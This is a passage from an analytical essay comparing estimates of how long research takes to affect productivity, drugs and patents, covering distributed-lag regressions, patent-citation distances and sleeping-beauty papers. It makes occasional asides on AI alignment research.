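Changing the question would not solve this problem. Beise and Stahl included the word "recent" to stop companies from answering that all of microelectronics depends on quantum theory. That answer would be true, but it would bring the share close to 100% in some industries, and readers would learn nothing about current research. Including the word, however, leaves quantum theory's contribution out of the results.

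A survey of AI companies would have the same problem. Their engineers could probably name the recent papers behind a particular safety technique, but would find it much harder to say whether alignment theory from the 2010s had shaped their idea of what could go wrong.

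## Estimating lags from research spending and productivity

Surveys and case histories capture only the research that people remember or can trace. Economists have also estimated lags from national statistics, by comparing a country's research spending with the later productivity of its industries. Academic science took about 20 years to affect manufacturing in one study, and public biomedical research took 17 to 24 years to lead to new drugs in another. The effect of American farm research peaked after 24 years and lasted for up to 50. All of these estimates depend heavily on assumptions, because even long records contain less information about timing than one might expect.

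### The equation

A typical model has two parts:

ln *P*ₜ = *a* + *β* ln *K*ₜ + *cZ*ₜ + *u*ₜ

*K*ₜ = *b*₀*R*ₜ + *b*₁*R*ₜ₋₁ + *b*₂*R*ₜ₋₂ + … + *b*₅₀*R*ₜ₋₅₀

*P*ₜ is productivity in year *t*, or output divided by an index of inputs such as land, labor and machinery. *K*ₜ is the stock of useful knowledge. Nobody can observe it directly, so the second line defines it in terms of research spending. *Rₜ₋ₖ* is the spending *k* years earlier, and *bₖ* is the weight on that year. The weights add up to 1 and form the estimated lag distribution. *β* is the percentage rise in productivity from a 1% larger stock. *Z*ₜ represents other influences, such as the weather, *c* is the size of their effect, *u*ₜ is chance variation and *a* is a constant. The economist looks for the values of *a*, *β*, *c* and the weights that best fit the productivity record.

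This method counts benefits that no case history records. *R* includes money that went to failed projects, and *P* reflects gains that arrived by any route, including the training of students. But the result is an average over all the research in the data, so it doesn't show which ideas mattered or what share of the ideas anyone used.

The weights also reflect gains across all farms, so most of the weight can fall long after a discovery is first used. Alston, Pardey and Ruttan (2008), in *Research Lags Revisited*, recount that Donald Jones proposed a practical way to breed hybrid corn in 1918. The first seed went on sale in Connecticut in 1920, but farmers began planting hybrids widely only in the 1930s, after breeders had adapted them to local conditions. Hybrids made up 80% of American corn by 1950 and almost all of it by 1960. A regression would therefore put most of the effect of Jones's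 work decades after 1918. These studies also usually measure the lag from when the money is spent, before there is any discovery to use.

### Why economists have to assume a shape

Research spending changes too smoothly for economists to estimate each of the 51 weights separately. Suppose it grew by exactly 4% a year. Spending ten years ago would then be 68% of today's, and spending 30 years ago would be 31% of it. *K*ₜ would be a fixed multiple of *R*ₜ whatever weights the economist chose, and changing the weights would change only the estimate of the constant *a*, so a lag of 2 years and a lag of 40 years would fit the data equally well.

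Actual spending is not quite so smooth, but American public spending on farm research grew by an average of 3.8% a year after inflation between 1889 and 2006. Only the departures from steady growth help economists estimate the lag, so a century of annual figures amounts to far fewer than 100 independent observations. Zvi Griliches, a pioneer of the method, concluded in 1979 that economists should assume a shape for the lag from prior knowledge, which he called "a moderation of our demands on the data".

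Studies of industrial research usually assume that the stock of knowledge loses a fixed share *d* of its value each year and gains that year's spending:

*K*ₜ = (1 − *d*)*K*ₜ₋₁ + *R*ₜ.

This is the geometric model, and a common choice for *d* is 15%. Research then has its greatest effect in the year of the spending, less than half that effect after five years, and less than a fifth after ten.

Many agricultural economists instead use shapes that rise and then fall, such as the gamma distribution, whose two parameters set how quickly the weights rise and how quickly they fade. Healthcare Economist (2013), a blog, plots two versions, with weights proportional to (*k* + 1)⁴ × 0.75ᵏ and (*k* + 1)⁹ × 0.7ᵏ. The table compares them with the geometric model, counting the year of spending as year 0.

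| Assumed shape | Peak | Half of the total effect by | Share by year 10 | Share by year 20 | Share by year 35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric, 15% a year | year 0 | year 4 | 83% | 97% | over 99% |
| Gamma, earlier peak | year 13 | year 15 | 24% | 74% | 98% |
| Gamma, later peak | year 24 | year 26 | 1% | 25% | 85% |

Someone who wants to know how much research pays off within ten years could get almost any answer from this table.

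Alston and colleagues call the geometric models "fundamentally implausible", even for applied industrial research, because they leave no time to do the research, develop a product or persuade anyone to adopt it. This objection seems right for the general effect of research on productivity. The models make more sense for the profit a company earns from its own research, because that profit can shrink quickly once rivals catch up.

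### Farm research: a peak after 24 years

Agriculture has some of the best data for this method. Alston and colleagues report a study that related productivity in 48 American states from 1949 to 2002 to public spending since 1890 on agricultural research and advice to farmers. In the best-fitting model, the effect of spending on productivity followed a gamma distribution that peaked at year 24 and lasted 50 years, though most of the effect came within 35.

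They also tried the model without logarithms, so that each extra dollar of knowledge, rather than each extra 1%, added the same amount to productivity. This moved the peak from year 24 to year 13. They preferred the logarithmic version because it performed better statistically, which is a good reason, and because it agreed better with what they already believed, which can't count as evidence for a long lag.

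Another popular shape, a trapezoid, peaks between years 10 and 15, and Alston and colleagues concede that the data can hardly distinguish it from theirs. The 48 states provide less independent evidence than their number suggests, because national trends affect all of them. The 50-year lag is also close to the longest the records could reveal, because the productivity data begin only 59 years after the spending data.

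The history of particular crops provides a separate check. Breeders need 5 to 10 years to develop a wheat variety, and in 2003 the average variety in American fields was about 12 years old, even excluding those from before 1900. Alston and colleagues put the average lag from breeding research to its effect on harvests at 15 to 25 years. This lag is strong evidence against the geometric model, but it doesn't show whether the peak comes at year 13 or year 24.

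New varieties also descend from old ones, which prolongs the effect of research. Pioneer 2375, a popular wheat released in 1989, has 133 recorded ancestors, and at least 31 of them date from 1920 or earlier. Breeders were therefore still benefiting from work done about 70 years earlier.

Private research seems to take effect sooner than public research. Jean-Paul Chavas and Thomas Cox found that private spending on farm research has its greatest effect after 5 to 10 years, while public spending does little at first and has a major effect after 15 to 25 years, according to UW–Madison CALS, the agricultural college where they worked. One would expect this difference if companies do the work closest to a product, and it may also help explain why Mansfield's companies reported such short lags.

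The newest estimate also supports a long lag. Wang, Alston and Pardey (2025), in *R&D lags in economic models*, tested the main rival models on long-run data for American agriculture. They rejected the models commonly used in studies of industry and economic growth, and again preferred a 50-year gamma distribution. In their model, a 10% larger stock of knowledge raises farm productivity by about 2%, and an extra dollar of research brings $18 in benefits. The study compares the lag shapes more directly than earlier work did, but it doesn't independently confirm that work because it comes from the same group and also uses American farm data.

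*Slow Magic* (Alston, Pardey and colleagues, 2023) argues that lags in other industries are also longer than economists usually assume. That is plausible, but the 50-year lag in agriculture may not apply elsewhere. A new crop variety has to suit the local soil, climate and pests, and thousands of separate farmers have to decide to plant it. Both are smaller obstacles for software, for example. But the farm figures include a lot of applied work and advice to farmers, so the lag for basic agricultural research alone is probably longer.

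### Scientific papers and manufacturing

In *Fundamental stocks of knowledge and productivity growth* (1990), the economist James Adams used papers from academic science to measure the knowledge available to American manufacturing industries, and related it to their productivity from roughly 1949 to 1983. He found a lag of about 20 years for science in an industry's own fields and a longer lag for science from other fields.

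Adams counted papers, so he measured lags from publication and left out the years spent on the research. His 20-year estimate therefore understates the full lag when compared with the farm estimates. It also comes much closer to measuring the lag for basic research than anything in Mansfield's surveys.

Science from other fields may take longer because it arrives indirectly. For example, a discovery in physics might first improve electronic components, then the instruments that use them, and only later the productivity of a chemical plant that buys the instruments.

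The estimate is still rough. A 35-year record contains fewer than two separate 20-year periods, and both scientific output and productivity mostly change slowly. Anything else that rose and slowed on a similar schedule, such as education, could produce a similar fit.

People can also confuse this lag with the rate at which knowledge becomes obsolete. Alston and colleagues cite the same Adams paper for an estimate that basic research loses 9% to 13% of its value each year. A study that applies this rate without including the delay before research reaches industry will make basic research look much faster than Adams found it to be.

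### Public biomedical research and new drugs

Andrew Toole measured the number of new drugs instead of productivity. In *The impact of public basic research on industrial innovation* (2011), he combined records of grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) between 1955 and 1996 with the drug industry's research spending and a measure of market size. He compared the number of new drugs across types of disease and over time. He estimated that a 1% larger stock of public basic research eventually led to 1.8% more new drugs, with a lag of 17 to 24 years between the public spending and a company's application for approval.

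An earlier version of the study covered seven classes of drugs from 1978 to 1994 and estimated the increase at 2.0% to 2.4%. SSTI, an organization that promotes technology-based economic development, reports that this version found an average lag of 17 to 19 years. The two versions agree fairly well, but they share a method and probably much of their data.

Toole also studied an intermediate step, how companies' research budgets respond to public research. *Does Public Scientific Research Complement Industry R&D Investment* (Toole, 2005) found that an extra dollar of public basic research led companies to spend another $8.38 on research after eight years, while an extra dollar of public clinical research led them to spend $2.35 more over three years. If companies respond to basic research after about eight years, much of the 17-to-24-year lag comes after that response.

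These estimates may overstate the effects. If a 1% larger stock always meant 1.8% more drugs, doubling the stock would more than triple the number of drugs. Public funders and companies may also move into a field at the same time because it has become promising, in which case some of the drugs would have arrived without the extra public money. The data also limit how long a lag can be measured, since grant records that begin in 1955 can't show a lag of more than 25 years for a drug that reached regulators in 1980.

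Other studies found weaker links. Toole noted that Acemoglu and Linn (2004) found no evidence that public science drove new drugs. Bhaven Sampat of Columbia University reviewed the literature at a workshop described in the National Research Council's *Measuring the Impacts of Federal Investments in Research* (2011). He reported that studies linking research funding for a disease to later drugs for it mostly show little effect. One likely reason is that basic research often helps with a disease other than the one that justified the grant.

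Sampat also described a study by Manton and colleagues that related death rates from 1954 to 2004 to earlier NIH funding. They found a connection for heart disease and stroke but weaker evidence for cancer and diabetes. Cancer research may still have achieved as much, because people who survive heart disease live long enough to get cancer, so progress against heart disease can hide progress against cancer.

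### How the lag changes the value of research

An economist who assumes too short a lag will often overestimate the return on research, because the benefits appear to arrive sooner than they do and recent spending is credited with the effects of older spending. Alston and colleagues compiled estimates of the return on agricultural research from 292 publications. The median was 56% a year among estimates that allowed for lags of up to 10 years, and 19% among those that allowed for more than 40. But the decline wasn't steady, since the median for lags of 21 to 30 years was 54%, and the studies differed in many other ways.

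The estimated return also depends on how it is calculated. In the study of 48 states, each dollar a state spent brought an average of $21 in benefits to that state and $32 to the whole country, at an interest rate of 3%. About a third of the benefits therefore went to other states and would not appear in a history of the state's own farms. Alston and colleagues converted the $32 into an average return of 22.7% a year, but Healthcare Economist gives a return of 9% to 10% from a later paper on the same research. The lower figure matches what an investor would earn over 50 years by reinvesting the benefits at 3% as they arrived. The higher figure assumes they could be reinvested at 22.7%, which is hard to believe over such a long period.

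Morris and colleagues cite an estimate for British cardiovascular research that shows the effect of the lag more simply. Research from 1975 to 2005 brought an estimated total return of 39% a year, of which 9 percentage points came from better health and the rest from wider benefits to the economy. The 9% assumes a lag of 17 years. It would be 13% with a lag of 10 years and 6% with a lag of 25.

A simplified calculation shows why. If £1 of research produced a single benefit worth £4.33 after *L* years, the annual return would be 4.33^(1/*L*) − 1, which is 16% for a lag of 10 years, 9% for 17 years and 6% for 25 years. The published return for a 10-year lag is lower than 16%, partly because real benefits are spread over many years.

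The 17-year lag in the cardiovascular estimate was an assumption rather than a result of the study. Researchers have measured medical lags poorly, so the range of 6% to 13% is more informative than the 9% figure.

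## Counting the years between papers and the patents that cite them

Regressions on national statistics can't show which ideas an industry used. Patents give some of that detail, because they list earlier work, including scientific papers with known publication dates. In one large study of these references, the average delay between a paper and a patent that cites it directly was 6.66 years. The delay rose to about 20 years for papers six citation links away from a patent. A European study found an average of only 3.7 years, but its oldest papers were little more than a decade old. The dates in all such studies are reliable, but the references are a much less reliable record of what inventors used.

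### How a patent comes to cite a paper

A patent applicant has to show that the invention is new, so the application lists "prior art", meaning earlier work that resembles the invention. Most of the work listed is earlier patents. *Relying on recent and temporally dispersed science predicts breakthrough inventions* (Ke, Teng and Min, 2024) counts 39.6 million references to patents and 3.4 million to papers in the US patents granted from 1976 to 2009.

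A patent's references have a legal purpose, which affects what gets cited. Dorta-González, Rodríguez-Caro and Dorta-González (2025), in *Linking Science and Industry*, point out that applicants have an incentive to cite as little as they can, because each reference may limit what they can claim as new. Scientists have the opposite incentive and cite broadly. Patent examiners also add references, sometimes to papers the inventor has never read. The US patent office has stricter disclosure rules than the European one, so American patents cite more papers.

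A patent can cite papers on its front page, in its main text, or in both. *In-Text Patent Citations* (Bryan, Ozcan and Sampat, 2019) reports that only 24% of the papers cited on front pages are also cited in the text, and only 31% of those cited in the text are also cited on the front page. A study that uses only front-page citations will therefore miss most of the papers cited in the text.

References to papers are hard to match because they are lines of text that may contain abbreviations and errors, whereas every patent has a number. Researchers now use software to match them. Clancy, in *How useful is science*, describes how Matt Marx and Aaron Fuegi matched the references in American and European patents to a large database of journal articles. Munari, Righi and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the Influence of ERC-funded Research on Patented Inventions*, compared the first author's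 surname, the title and the DOI, a permanent code that identifies a paper. They accepted a match if two of the three agreed, checked it by hand if only the title or only the DOI did, and rejected it if only the surname did. Such methods have a low error rate, and Ke and colleagues put the accuracy of theirs at 97%.

### Distance from a patent

Patents never cite most papers directly, but they may cite other papers that build on them. Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones measured these indirect links in *The Dual Frontier* (2017), using 4.8 million American patents from 1976 to 2015 and 32 million papers from 1945 to 2013.

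They gave a paper a distance of 1 if at least one patent cites it. Any other paper's distance is one more than the smallest distance among the papers that cite it. A patent has a distance of 1 if it cites a paper, 2 if it cites no paper but cites a patent at distance 1, and so on.

Here is an invented example, in which each arrow points to a later document that cites the earlier one:

Paper A (1985) → Paper B (1992) → Paper C (1999) → Patent X (2006) → Patent Y (2010)

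| Document | Distance | Years until Patent X |
|---|---|---|
| Paper A | 3 | 21 |
| Paper B | 2 | 14 |
| Paper C | 1 | 7 |
| Patent X | 1 | – |
| Patent Y | 2 | – |

If a new patent cited Paper A directly in 2012, Paper A's distance would fall from 3 to 1. The new route would have fewer links but span 27 years instead of 21, so a shorter distance doesn't always mean a shorter delay.

Ahmadpoor and Jones found that 61% of patents connect to a paper and 80% of papers connect to a patent, not counting papers that nobody has cited, which can't connect to anything. Jones said in Jyoti Madhusoodanan's *The Surprisingly Short Journey from Ivory Tower to Patent Office* (2017) that he had not expected that share to be so high.

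Most of the connections are indirect. *Mapping the Links Between Science and Technology With Citations and Semantics* (Liu, Amdaoud and colleagues, 2024) reports that in these data the most common distance for a connected paper is 3, and that only 10% of connected papers have a distance of 1. Patents therefore directly cite about 8% of all papers that have been cited at least once. Munari and colleagues list two other studies, one that found 11% for papers published in natural science and engineering in 2001, and another that found 3.2% for papers in all fields from 2008 to 2017. The second figure is lower partly because it includes the social sciences and humanities, and partly because its papers were newer.

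### The delay at each distance

The mean delay was 6.66 years at distance 1 and about 20 years at distance 6, so each link after the first added about 2.7 years on average. Jones concluded that science leads to practical uses within a couple of decades, not 50 or 100 years.

The range of dates in the data made long delays difficult or impossible to observe. A delay of 100 years could not appear, because the papers start in 1945 and the patents end in 2015. A delay of 50 years could appear only for papers published by 1965, and most of the scientific literature is newer than that. The data is also biased in the other direction, because the patents start in 1976. If a 1960 patent cited a 1950 paper, the data would omit it, and the shortest delay that could be recorded for that paper is 26 years. But recent papers greatly outnumber old ones, so the measured average delay is probably too short.

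### Which fields are closest

Mathematics was the field furthest from patents, with a mean distance of 4.97. In computer science, by contrast, patents directly cited 42% of the connected papers. Nanotechnology and materials science were also close to patents. Munari and colleagues list artificial intelligence among the kinds of patent closest to science, along with molecular biology, combinatorial chemistry and superconducting technology. Patents for locks and envelopes were among the least likely to cite papers.

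If the delay rises evenly with distance, a typical connected paper in mathematics would take about 17 years to reach a patent. The match with medicine's 17 years is a coincidence. Foundational alignment research of the kind Soares and Fallenstein proposed is closer to mathematics and logic than to most computer science, so it probably won't have the short delays of computer science as a whole.

In artificial intelligence, it can also be hard to separate science from technology. Liu and colleagues ask whether the transformer, the design behind modern language models, is science or technology. When the same people publish an idea and build a product from it, the lag between paper and patent may be close to zero, but we learn little from that lag about how far back the research behind the idea goes.

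Liu and colleagues studied lags in several advanced fields, including quantum cryptography and CRISPR, a method of editing genes. They found that discoveries affect inventions in their own field sooner than those in other fields. Adams had found the same pattern in manufacturing with a quite different method, which used scientific papers and productivity statistics.

Newer work has added little about lags. Dorta-González and colleagues compared 117,590 papers from 2014 to 2023 in six fields, from pharmacology to mathematics, and found that the number of patent citations a paper receives depends on its field, its year of publication and whether it is free to read. However, they included only papers that at least one patent had cited, so their results can help explain why some of these papers have more patent citations than others, but not what share of a field's papers patents cite. Their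 data also can't include lags longer than about ten years.

Some of the apparent differences between fields also come from citation habits. In *Reliance on Scientific Ideas in Patenting*, Arts and Melluso searched patents for ideas that first appeared in scientific papers and checked whether the patents cited those papers. Patents in chemistry and physics cited them much more often than patents in mechanical engineering, so mechanical engineers may use as much science as chemists but cite less of it.

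### The European figure of 3.7 years

The European Research Council (ERC) funds basic research in all fields. Munari and colleagues traced 6,671 of its projects to 172,683 papers, and those papers to 34,513 patent applications that cited them. The average delay from paper to application was 3.69 years. Science|Business reported this under a headline about basic research in general, *Basic research takes an average of 3.7 years to be cited* (2023).

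The study by Munari and colleagues covers much too short a period to capture patent citations that take many years to appear. The projects in their sample began between 2008 and 2016, and they searched a patent database released in autumn 2021. Patent offices keep applications secret for 18 months, so the database was fairly complete only up to about spring 2020. On average, a paper came out 3.7 years after its project began (this is separate from the 3.7 years given earlier). The average paper from a project that began in 2012 therefore appeared in late 2015 and had less than five years to collect patent citations, while one from a project that began in 2016 had a few months at most.

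The project dates also suggest truncation. If the cited papers had been typical of their projects, the average time from the start of a project to the patent application would have been 3.70 + 3.69, or about 7.4 years, but it was 5.56 years. The patents must mostly have cited papers from early in the projects, as one would expect if later papers hadn't yet had time to be cited. Elsewhere in their report, Munari and colleagues give the average time from paper to patent as 3.07 years, so the average is uncertain even for this sample.

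The study is more useful for following research forward, because it includes the projects and papers that no patent cited. Patents had cited 7.5% of the papers, and at least one paper from 45% of the projects. The share of projects with a cited paper was 61% in the life sciences, 46% in the physical sciences and engineering, and 7% in the social sciences and humanities. Only about 10% of projects had reported a patent of their own, and only 6% of the citing applications came from the project's own team. Counting only the researchers' own patents would therefore miss most of the links to technology.

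The share of projects with a patent citation depends strongly on when the project started.

| Project began | Share with at least one patent citation |
|---|---|
| 2008 | 58% |
| 2009 | 61% |
| 2010 | 55% |
| 2011 | 60% |
| 2012 | 51% |
| 2013 | 47% |
| 2014 | 43% |
| 2015 | 32% |
| 2016 | 26% |

The decline after 2011 is mostly due to later projects having had less time to be cited. The lack of any trend from 2008 to 2011 suggests that most projects that will ever earn a patent citation do so within about ten years. This may not be true of individual papers, because the average project produced 26 papers and needs only one citation to count.

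### Longer records, longer lags

Arts and Melluso studied patents granted up to 2023 and papers going back to 1901. The cited papers were on average 10 years old when the inventor applied for the patent. The averages in the three studies, 3.7, 6.66 and 10 years, rise with the length of the record. The studies differ in other ways. For example, Arts and Melluso also counted papers cited in a patent's main text. Still, we would expect this order if the cutoff had a large effect on each result.

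Even a record of unlimited length would give too short a lag, because the number of papers published each year keeps growing. Suppose it grows by 4% a year, and inventors use each paper either 5 or 25 years after publication, with equal probability. The average lag is 15 years. But in the references of patents filed today, papers from 5 years ago would outnumber papers from 25 years ago by more than two to one, because scientists published more of them, so the average age of the cited papers would be only about 11 years.

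Ke and colleagues found that patents citing more recent papers received more citations themselves and were more likely to be among the top 5% in their field and year. The advantage was smaller when the cited papers were all of similar age, so the most influential patents seem to combine new science with considerably older work. The papers a patent cited were generally older than the patents it cited.

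### Papers that wait for recognition

Some papers attract almost no attention for decades and then become widely cited. Researchers call them "sleeping beauties". Carrel's work on blood vessel surgery, which surgeons ignored for 30 years, is a similar case from before citation databases existed.

Early studies defined a sleeping beauty by cutoffs, such as a minimum number of quiet years followed by a minimum number of citations. Different cutoffs gave very different counts. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and identifying Sleeping Beauties in science*, proposed a measure that needs no cutoff. Let *cₜ* be the number of citations a paper receives in year *t* after publication, and let *m* be the year in which that number peaks. Draw a straight line from the paper's citations in year 0 to its citations in year *m*, and let *ℓₜ* be the height of the line in year *t*. The "beauty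 coefficient" is

*B* = the sum, from *t* = 0 to *t* = *m*, of (*ℓₜ* − *cₜ*) ÷ max(1, *cₜ*).

*B* is large when a paper's citations stay far below the line for a long time. Suppose a paper receives no citations until year 20, when it receives 20. The line rises by one citation a year, so *B* is 0 + 1 + 2 + … + 19 = 190. If the citations had risen steadily from 0 to 20, they would have followed the line and *B* would be 0.

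When they applied this to 22 million papers, they found a continuous range of values, with no gap between sleeping beauties and ordinary papers. Delayed recognition was less exceptional than earlier studies had suggested, and the attention often came from a different discipline. Because the range has no natural cutoff, the percentage of papers that count as sleeping beauties, whether among papers in general or among those that patents cite, depends on where one draws the line.

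The coefficient counts citations by scientists, but inventors may notice a paper at a different time. Anthony van Raan studied sleeping beauties cited in patents and found that the first patent citation can come before or after other scientists notice the paper. Dorta-González and colleagues use "sleeping beauty" more loosely, for any paper that goes a long time before a patent cites it.

Patent citations are a poor way to measure the longest delays. Arts and Melluso estimated how likely a patent is to cite the paper that introduced an idea it uses. The probability falls steeply with the paper's age and is close to zero after 25 years. An inventor who revives a 40-year-old idea will therefore usually cite either no paper or a newer one on the same subject.

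### Do the references show what inventors used?

Surveys of inventors, summarized by Arts and Melluso, suggest that the references contain both kinds of error. Among patents whose inventors said they had relied on scientific research, 30% to 65% cited no papers. Among the papers that patents did cite, roughly 50% to 70% had not been important to the invention.

Arts and Melluso also checked how often patents cite a paper that the inventor must have known. Among patents that used an idea from a paper by one of their own inventors, only 36% cited the paper. For example, the discoverers of adiponectin, a hormone that fat tissue produces, did not cite their own discovery in their first patent on it. Even when an inventor had already cited the source paper in an earlier patent, only 56% of the patents cited it.

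The citations missing from patents are mostly to older papers and to papers on less similar subjects. Both probably have longer lags, so the omissions also make the published averages too short.

The errors also weaken the finding that 80% of papers connect to a patent. Arts and Melluso cite a survey of 9,000 academics, who reported that more than half of the papers they had referenced had only a minor influence on their work. If half of all references reflect a real influence, the chance that all three links in a chain do is only one in eight. Many papers connect to patents through more than one chain, which improves the odds, but the 80% is better read as an upper limit on the share of papers that contributed to a patent.

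To avoid relying on citations, Arts and Melluso searched the full text of 7.7 million American patents for phrases that had first appeared in scientific papers, such as "monoclonal antibody". These ideas were 46 years old on average, compared with 10 years for the cited papers. Several checks suggest that the phrases track the use of science. Compared with a similar patent without the phrase, a patent containing it was 67 times as likely to cite the paper that introduced it. Laboratories whose managers reported using more public research also had more such phrases in their patents.

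However, the 46 years measures the age of the ideas that patents use, not how long those ideas took to reach first use. "Epidermal growth factor" first appeared in a 1967 paper and has since appeared in more than 23,000 patents. A patent filed in 2017 that mentions it counts as using a 50-year-old idea, no matter how many earlier patents had used it. The method also sets a low bar for using science, since 96% of patents contain at least one scientific phrase. It includes old ideas that an industry takes for granted, which Beise and Stahl tried to exclude by asking only about recent research. The 46 years is good evidence that science stays in use for a long time, which a regression on productivity would detect and a citation count would miss.

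In the text search, 43% of the phrases that appear in both papers and patents appeared in a patent first. For instance, the company Immunex described how to produce the immune protein interleukin-7 in a 1988 patent application, and scientists have since used the term in 997 papers. A study that counts only references from patents to papers will miss these negative lags.

### From a patent to a product

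A patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention, but it doesn't require anyone to make or sell it. The European Research Council's *Use of patents* (2025) reports on a survey of researchers whose ERC projects had led to patent applications. About 44% of their inventions had found commercial use, according to ERA Portal Austria's *New ERC report illustrates how ERC grantees commercialise their patented inventions* (2025). Commercial use includes licensing, and a licensed invention may still need years of development. The 44% also covers only the researchers' own patents, and the rate may be different for the companies that file about half of the patents citing ERC papers.

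The time from patent to product depends on the industry. Drug companies usually apply for a patent before human trials, and trials and approval take about eight years for a typical drug. Adding those years to the 6.66 years gives about 15 years from a paper to a drug on the market, and longer if the paper's influence was indirect. A software company can release a product in the same year it applies for a patent, or without applying for one.

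Research can also be useful without contributing to anything patentable. That is probably the main reason patents had cited so few of the ERC's projects in the social sciences and humanities. Patent citations would also miss some useful alignment research. If a theoretical paper persuaded an AI company to change how it tests its models, the company would have no need to file a patent, and the paper would count as unused.

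## How the estimates compare and whether lags are shortening

Estimates of the research lag range from under 4 years to more than 40, but they conflict much less than they seem to. Estimates of about 7 years mostly measure how soon inventors directly use recent research. Estimates of 20 years or more mostly count from early work on a subject, or until the results have spread through an industry. The evidence that lags are getting shorter is weak, and the best of it concerns patents that cite other patents.

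The table lists the main studies from the shortest typical lag to the longest.

| Study | Start | End | Direction | Time limit | Typical lag in years | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Munari and colleagues | Paper | Patent application citing it | Forward | About 12 years at most | Mean 3.7 | – |
| Ahmadpoor and Jones, direct citations | Paper | Patent citing it | Citation links | Up to 70 years | Mean 6.66 | – |
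| Mansfield, 1991 | Last academic finding needed | First sale | Backward | 15 years | Mean 7 | Industry means from 4.2 to 9.8 |
| Project Hindsight | Directed scientific event | Weapon design | Backward | About 20 years | Median 9 | 20 or more for undirected science |
| Toole | Public research spending | Application for drug approval | Statistical | Grants since 1955 | 17 to 24 | – |
| Adams | Papers | Manufacturing productivity | Statistical | 35-year productivity record | About 20 | Longer for science from other fields |
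| Ahmadpoor and Jones, six links | Paper | Patent six links away | Citation links | Up to 70 years | Mean about 20 | – |
| Battelle, 1973 | First conception | First realization | Backward | No fixed limit | Median 20.5 | 6 to 32 |
| TRACES | Non-mission research | Innovation | Backward | Roughly 50 years | Most often 20 to 30 | About 90% over 10 |
| Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues, 2008 | First description of a treatment | Highly cited article | Backward | No fixed limit | Median 24 | Middle half 14 to 44 |
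| Alston and colleagues | Public research spending | Farm productivity | Statistical | 50 years | Peak at 24 | Most of the effect within 35 |
| McNamee and colleagues | Early growth of research on a drug's target | Approval | Backward | No fixed limit | Median 36 | – |
| Arts and Melluso, text search | First paper with a phrase | Any later patent using it | Text matching | Papers since 1901 | Mean 46 | – |
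| Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues, 2003 | Promising article | License | Forward | About 20 years | Too few successes | 5% licensed |

### Seven years or 20?

Studies that applied different definitions of the lag to the same data give the clearest evidence that the definition affects the estimate. Ahmadpoor and Jones found a lag of 6.66 years for direct citations and about 20 years for papers six links away. *The Impact of Responsible AI Research on Innovation and Development* (2024) reports that papers on responsible AI took more than eight years on average to reach a patent but only about one year to reach a public code repository, though those on fairness and accountability could take more than five.

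The measured lag depends on where the count starts. *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation* (Chen and Esposito, 2026) describes a battery material whose inventors drew on knowledge of layered oxide structures and of how copper gains and loses electrons, both of which had reached China decades earlier. They also needed a new discovery, by scientists in Beijing, that copper can do this reversibly inside such an oxide. Mansfield's method would start the lag at the Beijing discovery, while a history like TRACES would start it decades earlier.

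Time limits have a similar effect. If Battelle had applied Mansfield's 15-year limit to its ten innovations, only three would have remained, with lags of 6, 9 and 13 years. The mean would have fallen from 19.2 years to 9.3.

Studies also differ in which statistic they call typical. In *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* (2006), Adams, Clemmons and Stephan modeled the chance that a later paper cites an earlier one after *L* years as proportional to

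e^(−*aL*) × (1 − e^(−*bL*)).

The first factor falls as the earlier paper goes out of date, and the second rises as word of it spreads. For the values they found, the most common lag is 1/*a* and the mean is about 2/*a*, or twice as long. (They put the median at 0.69/*a*, but this must be a slip, since only about 15% of citations would have arrived by then. The formula gives about 1.68/*a*.)

The choice of statistic and time limit helps explain why Mansfield's estimate was seven years and Adams's estimate for manufacturing was 20. Branstetter and Ogura found that the most common lag between papers from California's research universities and the American patents citing them was 8.33 years. The corresponding mean is 16.7 years, which Adams and colleagues point out is not very different from Adams's 20. Excluding lags longer than 15 years lowers the mean to about 8.4 years, close to Mansfield's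 seven.

### What the definitions leave unexplained

Studies that measured nearly the same thing still disagree somewhat. Battelle's ten famous innovations typically took at least twice as long as the 186 medical ones that Comroe and Battelle tabulated, probably because famous cases are unusually slow. Gellman Associates, which set no time limit, found an average of only 7.2 years for inventions that began at universities.

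Estimates for direct patent citations also differ. The World Intellectual Property Organization's *World Intellectual Property Report* (WIPO, 2026) puts the average wait for a paper's first patent citation at about ten years, compared with Ahmadpoor and Jones's 6.66 years and the 16.7 years implied by Branstetter and Ogura's result. Branstetter and Ogura measured to the year the patent was granted, which adds about two years, and the fitted curve includes citations that would arrive after the data end. These differences probably don't explain the whole gap.

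In studies without tight time limits, the average lag before direct use runs from about 7 to 17 years. Typical lags from early research in a field to a product or broad economic effect run from about 17 to 36 years. Both ranges describe research that somebody eventually used.

### When lags are shorter

Lags tend to be shorter when researchers know what problem they are trying to solve. Hindsight found this for weapons, and promising medical discoveries with a company author moved into clinical testing about eight times as fast as those without one. These correlations may not be causal, because sponsors and companies may choose work that is already close to use.

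Fields close to application also tend to have shorter lags. *The changing geography of the international diffusion of technological knowledge*, a background paper for WIPO's report, cites a finding by Pezzoni and colleagues that technologies with a high scientific content are slower to take off but have more impact in the long run. This too is a correlation, and it is partly true by definition, since people tend to call a field close to application when its results reach products in a few steps.

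However, *The role of preprints in open science* (Wang, Chen and Yang, 2025) cites research that found basic papers typically reach patents sooner than other papers. This lag can be measured only for papers that a patent eventually cites, so inventors may pick up basic papers either quickly or not at all. Ideas close to application also don't necessarily spread quickly among researchers. In the data used by Adams and colleagues, the most common citation lag between universities was 1.75 years in physics and 4.25 years in computer science. They differed partly because computer science journals took longer to review papers.

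The best causal evidence concerns complementary tools, the other things an idea needs before anyone can use it. Gibbon needed heparin for his heart-lung machine, and lasting kidney transplants had to wait for drugs that prevent rejection. The missing tool clearly caused some of the delay in both cases, but the effect of missing tools on the average lag is less certain. McNamee and colleagues found that drugs took three years less to develop when their targets were well understood at the start of trials, but this is a correlation and could come from how they divided the drugs.

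### Why recent research can look faster

Anyone comparing old and new research has to allow for slow cases that have not finished. Suppose researchers make the same number of discoveries every year, and all of them come into use after lags spread evenly from 1 to 20 years. The lags never change. At the end of 2025, the record would nevertheless look like this:

| Year of discovery | Share in use by the end of 2025 | Average lag of those in use | Share in use within five years |
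|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 100% | 10.5 years | 25% |
| 2010 | 75% | 8 years | 25% |
| 2015 | 50% | 5.5 years | 25% |
| 2020 | 25% | 3 years | 25% |

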